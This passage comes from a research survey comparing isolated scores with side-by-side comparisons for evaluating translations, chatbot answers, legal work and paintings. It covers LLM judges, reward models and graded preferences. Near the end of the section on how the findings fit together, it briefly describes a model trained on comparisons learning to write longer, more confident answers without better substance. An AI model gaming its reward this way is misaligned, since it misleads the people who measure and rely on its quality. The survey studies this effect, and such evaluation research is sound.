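The way scores are averaged can matter even more. *In the Blind* (2026) analyzes the published judgments from the 2026 contest, which contain 102,060 annotated items and 561,481 marked errors from 48 systems. The paper's own entry came 13th out of 44 when every segment counted equally and 20th when every document did, while human post-editing of machine output rose from eighth to second. The ranks changed because each spoken text was a single segment, while one software document could have 37. Spoken texts made up a fifth of the entry's segments but two thirds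 of its documents, and the entry did badly on them. An absolute scale avoids the argument about ties, but evaluators still have to decide whether to weight segments or documents equally.

The switch also made it harder to compare results across years. *Pterodactyl* (2026) describes an automatic evaluator that had to separate translations with errors from those without. Its developers had only older ESA data to tune it on, and could not know beforehand whether the dividing line would be the same for contrastive judgments. They settled for a system that would still work if the line moved somewhat.

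Popov and colleagues went further than WMT and had people judge eight English–Russian translations at once. Their 13 linguists took a median of 6.3 minutes per segment for each system, against 34 seconds at WMT, and marked about seven times as many errors. Their scores separated the eight translations into seven statistically distinct groups, while WMT's scores for the same segments separated them into two. A second team, with less specialized training and using ordinary ESA, also saw all eight translations together. They took 2.5 minutes, marked five times as many errors as WMT's annotators, and separated six groups. Because both teams also differed from WMT's in skill and time spent, the study can't isolate the effect of showing eight translations at once. It does show that people can work carefully with eight paragraph-length texts if they are paid for the time.

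### Lessons for open-ended answers

The results above may apply less well to chatbot responses, because a translator can check every sentence against the source, while someone judging a chatbot's advice on buying a used car has only the question.

Much of the benefit of side-by-side marking depends on the two outputs having the same content. Two translations of a sentence put the same words in nearly the same place, so an annotator who finds an error in one can easily check the same spot in the other, but two answers about used cars may cover different topics in a different order. The gain in consistency should therefore be largest for tasks such as summarizing a given document or solving a math problem, and smallest for advice and creative writing. Side-by-side marking will probably also save less time on chatbot answers, because many chatbot prompts are one line long, while the translations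 on a WMT screen share a whole source document, sometimes a video.

Comparison may be more useful for judging the completeness of answers to open questions than WMT's results suggest. Translation annotators find omissions by going through the source, and contrastive ESA provides a tag to click for missing text. Open questions have no source text to check an answer against, but a second answer can partly serve that purpose, as in the used-car example.

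Error marking can also miss weaknesses that aren't errors, and this problem is likely to be worse outside translation. Literary texts received the highest scores at WMT in 2025, although few translators would call them the easiest to translate. One explanation the organizers offered is that annotators who look for errors give high scores to a translation that has none, even if it has lost the author's voice. An open-ended answer can also be dull and evasive without containing errors, so developers who ask annotators to mark mistakes in such answers need a separate question about overall quality.

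Other lessons apply even without a source text. The rules for ties, opponents and the unit of averaging can change which model wins even when the judgments stay the same, so a developer should fix them before seeing the results. Raters should see each output beside randomly chosen others. Crowdworkers who could judge weak systems adequately may not be able to judge strong ones, as WMT found with direct assessment. A developer who changes formats should collect both kinds of judgment on the same outputs for a while, as WMT did in 2016, because otherwise nobody can tell whether a higher score comes from a better model or from the change in format.

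## Experiments that collected both scores and comparisons

A few studies have collected both scores and comparisons for the same language model outputs, and their findings seem to conflict. Lawyers recognized better legal work more often when they compared answers than when they scored them, but AI judges that compared answers were more easily swayed by a confident tone. Each study changed several design choices at once, which limits what its result can show.

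### Scores and choices for the same 500 pairs

*Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) used 500 pairs of answers from Alpaca-7B, a small open model. Thirteen crowdworkers scored the answers one at a time, from 1 to 7. Another 13 saw both answers side by side and either picked the better one or called them equal. The researchers pooled three people's judgments in each format and checked whether the higher-scoring answer was also the one people chose.

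The table gives the percentage of pairs with each combination of verdicts.

| | Choice: equal | Choice: first answer | Choice: second answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores: equal | 13.3 | 12.4 | 15.1 |
| Scores: first answer higher | 8.2 | 13.1 | 7.8 |
| Scores: second answer higher | 9.3 | 6.4 | 14.2 |

Scores and comparisons agreed on 40.6% of pairs. On another 45%, one format produced a tie and the other a winner, which accounts for three quarters of the disagreement. The two formats produced opposite winners on only 14.2% of pairs, but that is about a third of the pairs on which both produced a winner.

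Ties also arose differently in the two formats. Workers who compared answers had to click a button labeled "use sparingly" to call them equal, while those who scored answers didn't know they were creating ties. In the paper's examples, the researchers also rounded the average scores, so answers averaging 5.67 and 6.33 would tie at 6.

Changing the format produced about as much disagreement as changing the person. Bansal and colleagues compared one person's choices with the majority of three others and found 62.7% agreement, giving half credit when only one side called a tie. Under the same rule, agreement between the scores and choices in the table is 63.1%. Random verdicts with the same share of ties would score roughly 55%.

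The match isn't exact, because the table pools three people's judgments in each format, and these should be steadier than one person's. The format may still account for some of the disagreement, but the scores were noisy enough to explain much of it. One person's score differed from the average of three others by 1.08 points, while the two answers in a pair differed by 1.58 points when both formats picked the same winner and by 1.28 when they picked opposite ones. If new people had scored the same answers, many of the close pairs would probably have reversed.

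People are also inconsistent when they repeat their own comparisons of close pairs. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, participants preferred the same response three days later in 73.9% of cases if they had first called it much better, but in only 58.6% if they had called it slightly better.

Bansal and colleagues also had people score two answers from 1 to 7 while seeing both. The resulting preferences disagreed with those from isolated scores on 58% of pairs, almost as often as direct choices did. People gave scores in both cases and only what they could see changed, so the result might suggest that the display matters most. However, nobody can tell how much of the 58% is ordinary noise without a second set of isolated scores.

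One example suggests that the formats can also direct attention to different qualities. The task was to write a fill-in-the-blank question that followed a long list of rules. People who scored the answers mostly checked the rules, and gave the first answer a 4 and the second a 2. Two of the three people who compared the answers preferred the second, and one of them explained that it turned the task into a riddle while the first was "kind of boring in comparison". This fits Hsee's evaluability hypothesis, since broken rules are easy to judge in a single answer but dullness may be easier to notice next to something livelier. The example doesn't establish a general pattern, though, and Bansal and colleagues describe nearly the opposite in their abstract, where people rated dense answers higher in isolation but favored accuracy in comparisons.

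### Each evaluation favored its own format

Bansal and colleagues next trained one reward model on scores and another on comparisons. Human judgments would have cost too much at this scale, so GPT-3.5 provided 24,600 isolated scores and 46,500 comparisons. They trained the first model to predict the scores by squared-error regression and the second with the Bradley–Terry loss, leaving out ties.

Alpaca generated 64 answers to each of 553 new instructions, and each reward model picked one answer per instruction. People then judged the picked answers against those from DaVinci-003, an OpenAI model, either by comparing the two or by scoring each one separately. The table shows how much each reward model raised Alpaca's win rate.

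| Reward model trained on | Gain when people compared answers | Gain when people scored answers |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 11.2 points | 4.3 points |
| Scores | 5.3 points | 5.0 points |

Training on comparisons looks twice as good as training on scores when people compare the answers, but slightly worse when they score them. The 0.7-point difference under scoring could easily be chance, since a win rate based on 553 instructions has a standard error of about two points. The stronger finding is that the comparison-trained model's lead of almost six points disappeared when people no longer saw the answers side by side.

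The two reward models were also trained with different losses, which could have caused the difference. To check, the researchers converted the scores into pairs and trained both models with the same loss. When GPT-3.5 compared answers, the model trained on direct comparisons had a win rate of 47.3%, against 45% for the model trained on converted scores. When GPT-3.5 scored answers, the model trained on converted scores did better, at 46% against 42%. Each model still did better when the evaluation matched its training data, so the pattern doesn't depend on the loss.

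A developer who trains and tests a model with the same format can therefore overestimate how much it has improved. These results can't show which reward model was better, because that would require a standard of quality independent of both formats.

### Lawyers judging answers of known quality

*JudgmentBench*, by Yang and colleagues, checked lawyers' comparisons and rubric scores against the intended quality of AI-written answers, which was intermediate, good or excellent. When the lawyers compared two answers, they picked the one from the higher level 66.9% of the time. When they scored answers with rubrics, the higher-level answer in a pair got the higher score 54.2% of the time, counting ties as half. The lawyers also took less time to compare answers than to score them.

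The gap looks much larger in the rank correlations from the same data, which are 0.908 for comparisons and 0.150 for rubrics. Both are averages over 30 tasks. Each task's correlation covers only three levels of quality, so without ties it can take only four values: 1 if the order is right, 0.5 if two neighboring levels are swapped, −0.5 if one level moves from one end to the other, and −1 if the order is reversed.

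Pooling judgments also widens the gap between comparisons and rubric scores. Each task had about 17 comparisons for each pair of levels. The majority of 17 independent judgments is right about 93% of the time if each judgment is right 66.9% of the time, but only about 64% of the time if each is right 54.2% of the time. The actual results were similar. Pooled comparisons ordered two levels correctly in 91% of cases, and average rubric scores did so in 57%.

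The poor rubric results may not apply to isolated ratings in general, since Yang and colleagues didn't collect overall scores. The rubric scores weren't fully isolated either, because each lawyer who scored a task rated all three answers to it.

Answers from two different levels received the same points on a rubric item about three quarters of the time. When the points differed, the better answer was only slightly more likely to receive more. Excellent answers received more points than good ones in 13.3% of item comparisons and fewer in 11.1%. Rubrics written to capture subtler differences in reasoning might have separated the levels better.

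Comparisons had a different weakness, which was sensitivity to answer length. In 99.3% of the original pairs, the answer from the higher level was longer. When the researchers reversed the lengths in 300 pairs, the share of excellent answers chosen fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

Their estimate of the role of length comes from a simple calculation. Suppose being longer adds L percentage points to an answer's chance of winning, being shorter subtracts L, and all the other differences add Q:

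50 + Q + L = 70.3

50 + Q − L = 43.7

This gives L = 13.3 and Q = 7.0, so length is associated with 13.3 of the original 20.3 points above chance, or about 66%. If the answers had been equally long, lawyers would have picked the excellent one about 57% of the time.

That is close to the rubrics' 54.2%, but the two figures aren't directly comparable. The rubric scores also came from answers whose length increased with quality, and the lawyers didn't rescore the lengthened answers with rubrics. The estimate is also imprecise because only 12 lawyers took part in the follow-up. The share of the advantage not associated with length could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 57%.

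Lawyers with at most three years' experience picked the answer from the higher level in about 75% of comparisons, while those with at least 20 years' experience did so in only 56%. The senior lawyers may have judged less carefully, or their standards for excellent legal work may have differed from the AI model's. If their standards differed, a high score on this test is weaker evidence of good judgment.

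### AI graders on the same legal tasks

Yang and colleagues also gave the tasks to eight AI graders. All eight identified the higher level more often when comparing than when using a rubric. The table shows how often the lawyers and five of the graders did so.

| Judge | Comparisons | Rubric scores |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyers | 67% | 54% |
| GPT-5.4 | 60% | 43% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 70% | 45% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82% | 53% |
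| Claude Sonnet 5 | 85% | 45% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 89% | 47% |

A program that always chose the longer answer would score 99.3%, so the highest figures don't prove that those graders understand legal quality better than lawyers do. Yang and colleagues found that surface features such as word count, sentence length and the number of headings helped predict the choices of the lawyers and both GPT models, most strongly for GPT-5.4-mini. In addition, the answers were written by another Claude model, so the Claude graders may have judged them by the same standard of excellence used to write them.

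GPT-5.4's rubric scores were worse than chance because of how the rubrics handle faults. On average, it awarded intermediate, good and excellent answers 9.4, 9.9 and 10.3 points for their merits, which is the right order. But it also deducted 1.9, 2.3 and 3.0 points for faults, leaving totals of 7.5, 7.6 and 7.3. Longer answers may contain more for a grader to object to. Without the deductions, GPT-5.4 put excellent answers above intermediate ones on 83% of tasks instead of 37%. Removing them made little difference to the lawyers' results. For GPT-5.4, the deductions therefore caused much of the apparent weakness of absolute rating.

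### Rewriting an answer's style

AI judges allow a more controlled test, because researchers can rewrite an answer's style and resubmit it without the judge remembering the first version. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) did this with four now-dated open models from the Llama and Qwen families. The judges either scored answers one at a time from 1 to 7 or compared two answers, seeing each pair in both orders.

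The researchers recorded which of two chatbot answers a judge preferred. They then had another model rewrite the losing answer to sound more assertive, more complex or more polite, with instructions not to change or correct any facts. The judge's preference flipped to the rewritten answer about 35% of the time when the answers were compared directly and about 9% of the time when each was scored in isolation.

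The three styles had nearly identical effects on comparisons, with average flip rates of 35.5%, 35.2% and 34.9%. The judges may have favored all three styles equally, or many flips may have come from rewriting of any kind. A neutral rewrite would separate these explanations by showing how often a judge changes its verdict when only the wording changes.

Coarse scores could also explain part of the difference. Suppose a judge's impressions of answers A and B are 6.3 and 5.9, and a more confident tone raises B to 6.4. The judge's preference flips from A to B in a comparison, but both answers still score 6 when rounded to whole numbers. Flipping less often doesn't make a judge's scores useful, since a judge that gave every answer a 6 would never flip.

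Tripathi and colleagues say they weighted each possible score by the judge's probability of giving it, which should produce fractional scores and few exact ties. But they report identical scores for 85 to 93% of pairs in a related test, so they probably rounded the scores before checking for ties.

That test used prompts with three formatting rules that a program could check, such as a required number of paragraphs. Both answers in each pair followed all the rules but differed in style. The instructions told the judges to consider only the rules, so each pair was a verified tie. When comparing the answers, the judges called a tie only 2 to 7% of the time, even though the instructions allowed ties.

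But coarseness can't explain everything. The researchers also compared answers that followed all the rules with answers that broke one, two or three. With the original answers, both formats could identify the better one, especially when the worse one broke several rules. When the researchers rewrote the worse answer to be more assertive, accuracy fell sharply for comparisons but stayed stable for scores.

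Suppose a judge's impression of answer A, which follows the rules, is 6.3, and its impression of answer B, which breaks one, is 4.3. A confident tone might raise B to 4.8. A would still win, both on rounded scores, 6 to 5, and in a comparison based on the same impressions. For comparisons to fail where scores succeed, seeing the answers together must have changed the judge's impressions, perhaps by making tone count for more. This is good evidence that comparison distracted these judges, but it covers only two of the four models and a task in which a judge can check each answer alone.

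Jeong, Park and colleagues (2024) had already reported an effect in the same direction in *The Comparative Trap*. AI judges of the time favored long-windedness and an authoritative tone more when they compared two outputs than when they judged each one alone.

### Ties that hide a real difference

A judge that calls more ties after someone tries to reduce its biases may have become fairer, or it may have become less able to tell good answers from slightly better ones. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) separates these cases by testing judges on pairs of equally good outputs, where a tie is correct, and on pairs with a moderate difference in quality, where a tie can hide a difference that matters.

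Newer judges also give many false ties when they score answers one at a time. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, asked GPT-5 to score chatbot answers from 0 to 100 and to compare them in pairs. GPT-5 used only about 20 of the available scores. On 7,000 pairs, its isolated scores tied 59.8% of the time, and its comparisons 3.9%.

On 3,662 pairs, GPT-5 gave both answers the same score although one had a higher stored reference score. When it compared the two answers directly, it picked the one with the higher reference score on 78.5% of these pairs, so it could often detect a difference that its scores didn't show. Its accuracy rose from 66% on pairs with small gaps in the reference scores to 94% on pairs with large ones. The reference scores are imperfect measures of quality, and if confident or long answers get higher reference scores, some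 of this accuracy may come from the same preferences that misled Tripathi's judges.

Isolated scores can also look more useful than they are for choosing among answers to one prompt. Across 5,000 prompts, GPT-5's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores, but much of that came from agreement about which prompts had better answers overall. Within a prompt, the correlation was only 0.27, and picking the highest-scored of four answers achieved 21% of the improvement that perfect choices would have brought.

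Comparisons didn't always solve this problem. On the 7,000 pairs, they raised the share of the possible improvement achieved from 21% to 61%, although some pairs included a deliberately bad answer and were very easy. But in a stricter test that compared all the pairs among four answers and accounted for the cost, comparisons did worse than isolated scores, both with a smaller judge, GPT-4.1-mini, and in a pilot with GPT-5. Landesberg therefore recommends testing a judge on the decision it will have to make.

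Some of the detail missing from the scores may be recoverable without comparisons. An AI judge assigns a probability to every possible score, even if it prints only one. *TrustJudge* (2025) describes a method that uses all of these probabilities to compute an average score. Two answers that both get a 4 can then have different averages, for example if the judge gave one of them a higher probability of a 5.

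More detailed scores won't help if the judge's scores are mostly noise. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) tested 12 AI judges on 5,000 prompts by having them score responses repeatedly. At least one rating in five differed from the most frequent score for the same response. Responses that had won an earlier comparison often averaged above 8 out of 10, and the losing responses scored only slightly lower.

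Comparisons are also unreliable when two texts are close in quality. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) tested six models as judges, including two small versions of GPT-5.4, and found that reversing the order of a pair changed the verdict mostly when the pair was close. The judges also contradicted themselves across sets of three texts, but seldom in a loop where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. More often, they called A and B equal and B and C equal, but picked a winner between A and C. A judge would be likely to do this if it could detect the sum of two small differences but neither difference alone.

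### Several outputs in one request

An AI judge can also score or rank three or more outputs in one request, which brings back the problem of irrelevant alternatives. Tripathi and colleagues had two Llama 3 models rank sets of three answers. They kept answers A and B and replaced the third answer, C, with D. They counted a reversal if a judge ranked A above B in the first set and B above A in the second.

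| Position of the replaced answer | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Last | 10.5% | 7.1% |
| First | 17.0% | 13.5% |

A and B stayed in the same positions within each test, so a change in their positions can't explain the reversals. The effect was larger when the replaced answer came first, which makes sense because a language model processes text in order, and an early answer can affect how it processes later ones. Some reversals may still have occurred because any change to a prompt can reverse the preference between two close answers. Replacing C with a lightly reworded copy of itself would be a useful control.

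Scoring several responses together gives a judge a point of reference but introduces order effects. *Scoring, Reasoning, and Selecting the Best!* (2025) describes problems with both approaches. Judges that see one response tend to repeat certain scores, while judges that see two or three often favor the first or last. In the paper's proposed method, a judge scores responses in groups of three, flips the order, and collects six scores for each response. Averaging across positions should reduce the position effect, but the method requires more or longer requests.

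*Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) found that scoring papers one at a time, scoring them in groups of five, and comparing them in pairs differed little in how well they ordered the papers. GPT-4o-mini, an older model, judged 232 submissions to a machine learning conference from their titles and abstracts. Huang and Zhou combined the pairwise results with Elo, a chess rating system that updates after every result.

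| Method | Rank correlation with human reviewers |
|---|---|
| One paper at a time | 0.42 |
| Scores for five papers together | 0.39 |
| Pairs, combined with Elo | 0.41 |
| Pairs in a Swiss tournament | 0.08 |

In each round, a Swiss tournament pairs papers that have had similar results so far. The Swiss method used about 930 comparisons and Elo used 1,160, so the number of comparisons probably doesn't explain why the Swiss method failed. How the pairs were chosen and how the results were combined mattered far more here than whether the judge scored papers or compared them.

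Isolated scoring and comparison did differ in how high they rated papers. Nearly all of the isolated scores fell between 6 and 8, while the human reviewers' scores averaged about 5. With a cutoff of 6 for acceptance, isolated scoring rejected only 4% of the papers that reviewers had scored below 6, while the Elo ratings from comparisons rejected 66%. This gap is partly due to scaling, because Huang and Zhou had stretched the Elo ratings to cover the whole range from 1 to 10, which by itself puts more papers below the cutoff.

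In a repeat of the test on 11,513 papers, each method's cutoff was set to reject the same share of papers as the reviewers had. Isolated scores agreed with the reviewers' decisions slightly better than Elo did and needed about a quarter as many requests. Neither method agreed with the reviewers well, which is unsurprising because the judge mostly saw abstracts, and comparing two abstracts can't reveal an error in an experiment that neither describes.

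### Side-by-side conversations

Researchers found similar conflicts before AI judges were common. In *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem* (2022), Smith, Hsu and colleagues had crowdworkers evaluate BlenderBot, a Facebook chatbot, against three variants of it. One variant had no minimum reply length, another was much smaller, and the third had no extra training on dialogue.

In one method, workers chatted and chose between two replies at every turn. In another, they read two complete conversations and chose the better chatbot. Other workers chatted with a single chatbot, marked whether each reply was good, and scored the chatbot from 1 to 5 at the end. The researchers converted these ratings to win rates by sampling ratings for two chatbots and checking which was higher. The table shows how often the standard BlenderBot won on the question of which chatbot people would rather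 talk to.

| How the variant differed | Two replies at each turn | Two whole conversations | One chatbot, each reply | One chatbot, final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No minimum reply length | 74% | 77% | 55% | 58% |
| Fewer parameters | 49% | 56% | 59% | 60% |
| No dialogue training | 93% | 70% | 64% | 71% |

No method was most sensitive in all three cases. When the chatbots differed only in reply length, side-by-side methods showed a large preference for longer replies, while single-chatbot methods showed a small one. Smith and colleagues suggest that differences in length are much easier to see side by side. For the chatbot without dialogue training, choosing between replies during a conversation gave by far the clearest result, perhaps because a reply that makes no sense is especially obvious to the person who has just asked the question.

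The researchers expected the standard BlenderBot to be better, but if users don't benefit from longer replies, the weaker preference found by single-chatbot methods may be more valid than a higher win rate. The methods also differed in whether people took part in the conversation or only read it, so the results don't isolate the effect of seeing two outputs. A fifth method, in which people compared conversations that each chatbot had with itself, gave broadly similar results on this question to comparing whole conversations between people and chatbots.

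The single-chatbot ratings varied from day to day, as studies of drift would predict. The variation was so large that the researchers had to collect ratings for all four chatbots at the same time.

### How the findings fit together

Most of these results make sense if seeing two outputs together makes a judge more sensitive to the differences between them, including differences in length and tone. Whether this improves accuracy depends on whether the better output also has the more attractive style.

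Suppose one answer is better than another by 1 point in substance, and the two also differ by 1 point in style. In isolated scoring, a judge gives style half the weight of substance, and the difference between the two scores has a typical random error of 2.5 points. In a comparison, style counts as much as substance, but the random error is only 2 points. If the errors follow a bell curve, the judge picks the better answer this often:

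| | Better answer has the more attractive style | Worse answer has the more attractive style |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated scores | 73% | 58% |
| Side-by-side comparison | 84% | 50% |

These invented numbers show that one judge can be more accurate with comparisons on some pairs and with scores on others. Yang and colleagues' original pairs resemble the first column, because the better legal answer was almost always the longer one. When the researchers reversed the lengths, the lawyers chose the excellent answer less than half the time. Tripathi and colleagues' confident-sounding, rule-breaking answers resemble the second column. In their verified ties, the answers didn't differ in substance, so any preference could only come from style or noise.

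Bansal and colleagues had no independent measure of quality, so if people weighed substance and style differently, this would have appeared only as disagreement. It would have been most visible on close pairs, where a small change in weights can change the winner. Noise also has its largest effect on close pairs, so the two causes are hard to separate in their data.

The explanation is still incomplete for human annotators, because the clearest evidence that comparison gives style more weight comes from AI judges. Smith and colleagues' results on reply length suggest the same effect in people, but nobody knew whether the longer replies in that test were better. A direct test would have people both score and compare answers whose substance and length varied independently. Yang and colleagues' 300 reversed pairs provide half of the data, and scoring the same answers in isolation would provide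 much of the rest.

Training a language model on comparisons can make later comparisons less reliable. At first, longer and more confident answers may be better on average, so comparisons work well. The model can then learn to write longer and more confident answers without improving their substance. Tripathi and colleagues tested a simple version of this by making the answers of the three lowest-ranked chatbots on a leaderboard more assertive. The chatbots rose considerably in a ranking based on comparisons and much less in one based on isolated scores.

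## Formats that combine scoring and comparing

Comparisons often separate close outputs that scores leave tied, but they don't show whether either output is good. Several designs are meant to collect both kinds of information from the same annotator. They differ mainly in what the annotator can see while scoring, which affects what the score means.

### Scoring first, then comparing

The most direct design is to ask annotators for scores and then for a ranking, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) used a two-response version in *HelpSteer2-Preference*. Annotators scored each response on five-point scales for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They then picked one of six options, ranging from the first response being much better to the second being much better, and wrote a reason for their choice. They couldn't choose a tie, but they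 could mark both responses as too bad to compare.

Each task presented both responses, so the scores aren't isolated ratings. An annotator who has just scored one response 4 and the other 2 is unlikely to prefer the second, so the comparison isn't fully independent of the scores. The two measures had a correlation of 0.90.

The comparison should add most when the scores tie. On pairs with equal helpfulness scores, annotators still showed a consistent preference 45.5% of the time, which Wang and colleagues take as evidence that comparing reveals finer differences. But this figure probably overstates the benefit, because guessing alone could produce many "consistent" preferences. Three to five people judged each pair, and the researchers kept only the three most similar judgments. If nobody could see a difference and everyone guessed between the two "slightly better" options, three annotators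 would all choose the same side 25% of the time. With four annotators, at least three would agree 62.5% of the time, and with five, at least three would always agree.

The researchers also dropped the 22% of pairs whose average preference rounded to zero. A reward model could have learned from those pairs that some responses are about equally good.

Scores and comparisons for the same responses allowed a fairer test of training methods than earlier datasets did. The table shows accuracy on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse response.

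| What the reward model learned from | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness scores | 93.0% |
| Comparisons, ignoring strength | 91.5% |
| Comparisons, with strength as a margin | 91.5% |
| Comparisons, with strength as a weight | 92.7% |
| Scores, then comparisons with strength as a weight | 93.7% |

Weighting by strength multiplies the penalty for a pair by 1, 2 or 3, so the model learns more from clear preferences. Chance could move these results by about half a point, so scores and weighted comparisons effectively tied. Training on both gave the best result, but by less than a point.

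The combined training didn't preserve the meaning of the scores. A model trained only on helpfulness scores usually returned numbers between 0 and 4, so a developer could discard every response it scored below 2. After comparison training and a further adjustment, the best model returned rewards from −33.5 to about 2.7, which could be interpreted only by comparison with the rewards for other responses to the same prompt. A developer who needs a cutoff should therefore also keep the model trained only on scores.

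### Scoring with several outputs in view

Annotators can also score each output while looking at all of them, which gives both scores and a ranking. *RankME* (Novikova, Dušek and Rieser, 2018) tested this on sentences that three systems had written from structured data. Crowdworkers used magnitude estimation, in which a reference sentence has a fixed score, such as 100, and a sentence that seems twice as good gets 200. They scored one sentence at a time against the reference in the plain version, and the competing sentences together in the RankME version.

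The table shows how well workers agreed when they judged each quality in a separate task. The measure is the intraclass correlation, which is 1 for perfect agreement.

| Quality judged | Six-point scale | One sentence against a reference | Several sentences together (RankME) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naturalness | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.42 |
| Overall quality | 0.41 | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| Informativeness | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.82 |

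For overall quality, most of the gain came from adding the reference and an open-ended scale rather than from showing workers sentences together. Asking about each quality separately mattered even more. When workers judged all three in one task, agreement on overall quality was only 0.10 with RankME and 0.22 with the plain version.

RankME scores each output relative to a reference, so the score depends on how good the reference is. A sentence scored 150 against a poor reference could be worse than one scored 80 against an excellent reference. Researchers may also discard how far apart the scores are. In a contest described in *Findings of the E2E NLG Challenge* (2018), workers scored five systems' sentences at a time, but the organizers ranked the systems with TrueSkill, which, as Novikova and colleagues had applied it, uses only wins, losses and ties.

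Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, used joint scoring for chatbot answers. In their study, 1,500 people held 8,011 conversations with 21 models. A participant wrote an opening message, read up to four answers from different models, and rated each one on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded a score from 1 to 100 but didn't show it, so that participants wouldn't anchor on earlier numbers. The model with the highest score then continued the conversation.

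Kirk and colleagues chose scores partly because researchers can turn scores into rankings but can't turn rankings into scores. They acknowledge that scoring is more demanding, which adds noise, and that one person's 70 may not mean the same as another's. When they ranked the models, they treated scores within five points of each other as ties.

Hiding the numbers probably doesn't remove range effects, judging by Zieliński's listening test. In later turns, PRISM participants scored two answers from the same model, which tended to be more alike, and the scores were closer together. This suggests that participants didn't stretch every batch over the whole slider, but the evidence is weak because two answers will often differ less than four do. The models had instructions to keep answers to 50 words or fewer, so PRISM doesn't show how well people can score four long answers at once.

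### Comparing with a strength of preference

Graded comparisons, such as "slightly better", record which output is better and roughly by how much, but not how good either output is overall. Annotators can also disagree about what counts as "slightly". Merging "better" with "slightly better" avoids that disagreement but loses information, as *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (2024) points out.

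A researcher who keeps the steps has to turn them into numbers. Margins and weights both require somebody to decide in advance how much more "much better" should count than "slightly better". Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, learn this from the data instead. Their model places thresholds along the range of possible reward gaps and assumes

P(step k or lower) = sigmoid(threshold_k − (r_A − r_B))

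Suppose the thresholds are 0.5, 1.5 and 3 on A's side, with matching negative ones on B's side. If A's reward is 1 higher than B's, annotators should call A much better 12% of the time, better 26%, and slightly better 24%. They should call the two about the same 20% of the time and prefer B the remaining 18%. Training adjusts the rewards and the thresholds together until these probabilities fit the recorded answers.

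In one test, this method made 282 errors on RewardBench, against 433 for a model trained on the same data without strength. Its advantage over simple uses of strength, such as margins and weights, was less consistent. Afsharrad and colleagues compared the methods on two datasets, three starting models and two benchmarks, and their main version came first in 7 of the 12 combinations.

Strength was hard to predict. On 448 new pairs, the model predicted the exact step 29.7% of the time and came within one step 72.5% of the time. Moving every training label by one step hardly changed its benchmark accuracy, which the researchers attribute to the learned thresholds, since these can adjust to the shift. The result suggests that a model can pick the better output without very precise strength labels.

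Some developers skip the reward model and use direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the language model directly on pairs. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026) added margins based on strength to DPO in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*. On 800 test prompts, with a reward model as the judge, answers from models trained with these margins beat those from plain DPO 50.6% of the time for a small model and 54.8% for a larger one. Only the larger model's result was clearly above chance.

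The researchers then tried correcting for answer length and estimating how uncertain preferences were for each prompt, both on the larger model. Adding either change to the margins gave a win rate of 56 to 57%, and adding both gave 65.3%. A competing method that corrects for length but ignores strength labels reached 58.9%, so correcting for length may help more than adding margins. Each result comes from a single training run.

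Asking labelers for an amount of money records the strength of a preference more finely than a few verbal steps can. Whitfill and Slocum trained one language model on these amounts and another on the choices alone. On new pairs, the model trained on amounts picked the labelers' preferred response 51.6% of the time, and the other model did so 51.1% of the time. Giving more weight to pairs with larger amounts raised these figures to 56.7% and 52.8%. But the model trained on amounts did worse on differences of style, at 55.6% against 66.7%, which is a sensible tradeoff for a developer who cares more about serious errors than about polish.

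### Scoring against fixed references

Annotators can score an output while looking at reference examples with known scores, which give them a shared standard they don't have to remember. Listeners in a MUSHRA test similarly hear the same anchors every time. The annotator's score is absolute, but it depends on who chose the references and how they scored them. References can also become outdated as outputs improve.

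Annotators can also compare a new output with scored references instead of scoring it directly. If it beats a reference scored 3 and loses to one scored 4, its score is probably between 3 and 4. This works well for items of one kind, such as essays on the same question. It is harder for chatbot answers, which would need references for each prompt.

### The same paintings, scored and compared

The most complete matched test of scores and comparisons used paintings, not model outputs. For *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) recruited 15 specialists in traditional Chinese painting to judge 150 works. Five judged 50 flower-and-bird paintings, five judged 50 landscapes, and five judged 50 figure paintings. All considered brush technique, color, composition, artistic conception and overall quality.

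The experts first scored every painting in their category from 1 to 5 on each quality. Reference paintings that illustrated the score levels stayed available in a side panel. After a two-day break, the same experts compared 612 of the 1,225 possible pairs in their category, choosing a winner or a tie for each quality.

| | Comparisons | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| Judgments | 45,900 | 3,750 |
| Total expert time | About 108 hours | About 7 hours |
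| Agreement on order (Kendall's W) | 0.795 | 0.697 |
| Agreement on individual pairs (Fleiss' kappa) | 0.373 | 0.306 |
| Pairs on which all five experts agreed | 42.4% | 28.7% |

Kendall's W is 1 when all the experts put the paintings in the same order and close to 0 when their orders are unrelated. W was higher for comparisons than for scores in 14 of the 15 combinations of category and quality. But this test favors comparisons, because an expert scored each painting only once per quality while comparing it with about 24 others, and combining that many judgments removes a lot of noise.

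To control for this, Zhao and colleagues turned each expert's scores into verdicts on the same 612 pairs. If an expert gave one painting a 4 and another a 3, the first won. Equal scores counted as a tie. The researchers then measured agreement one pair at a time with Fleiss' kappa. The advantage of comparisons was smaller but remained in 12 of the 15 combinations.

Practice could explain some of what was left, because the experts always compared the paintings after scoring them. The experts also used the scale differently despite having the references. Their average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and the share of their scores that were 1 or 5 ranged from 10% to 81%, although some of this variation may reflect differences between the three categories.

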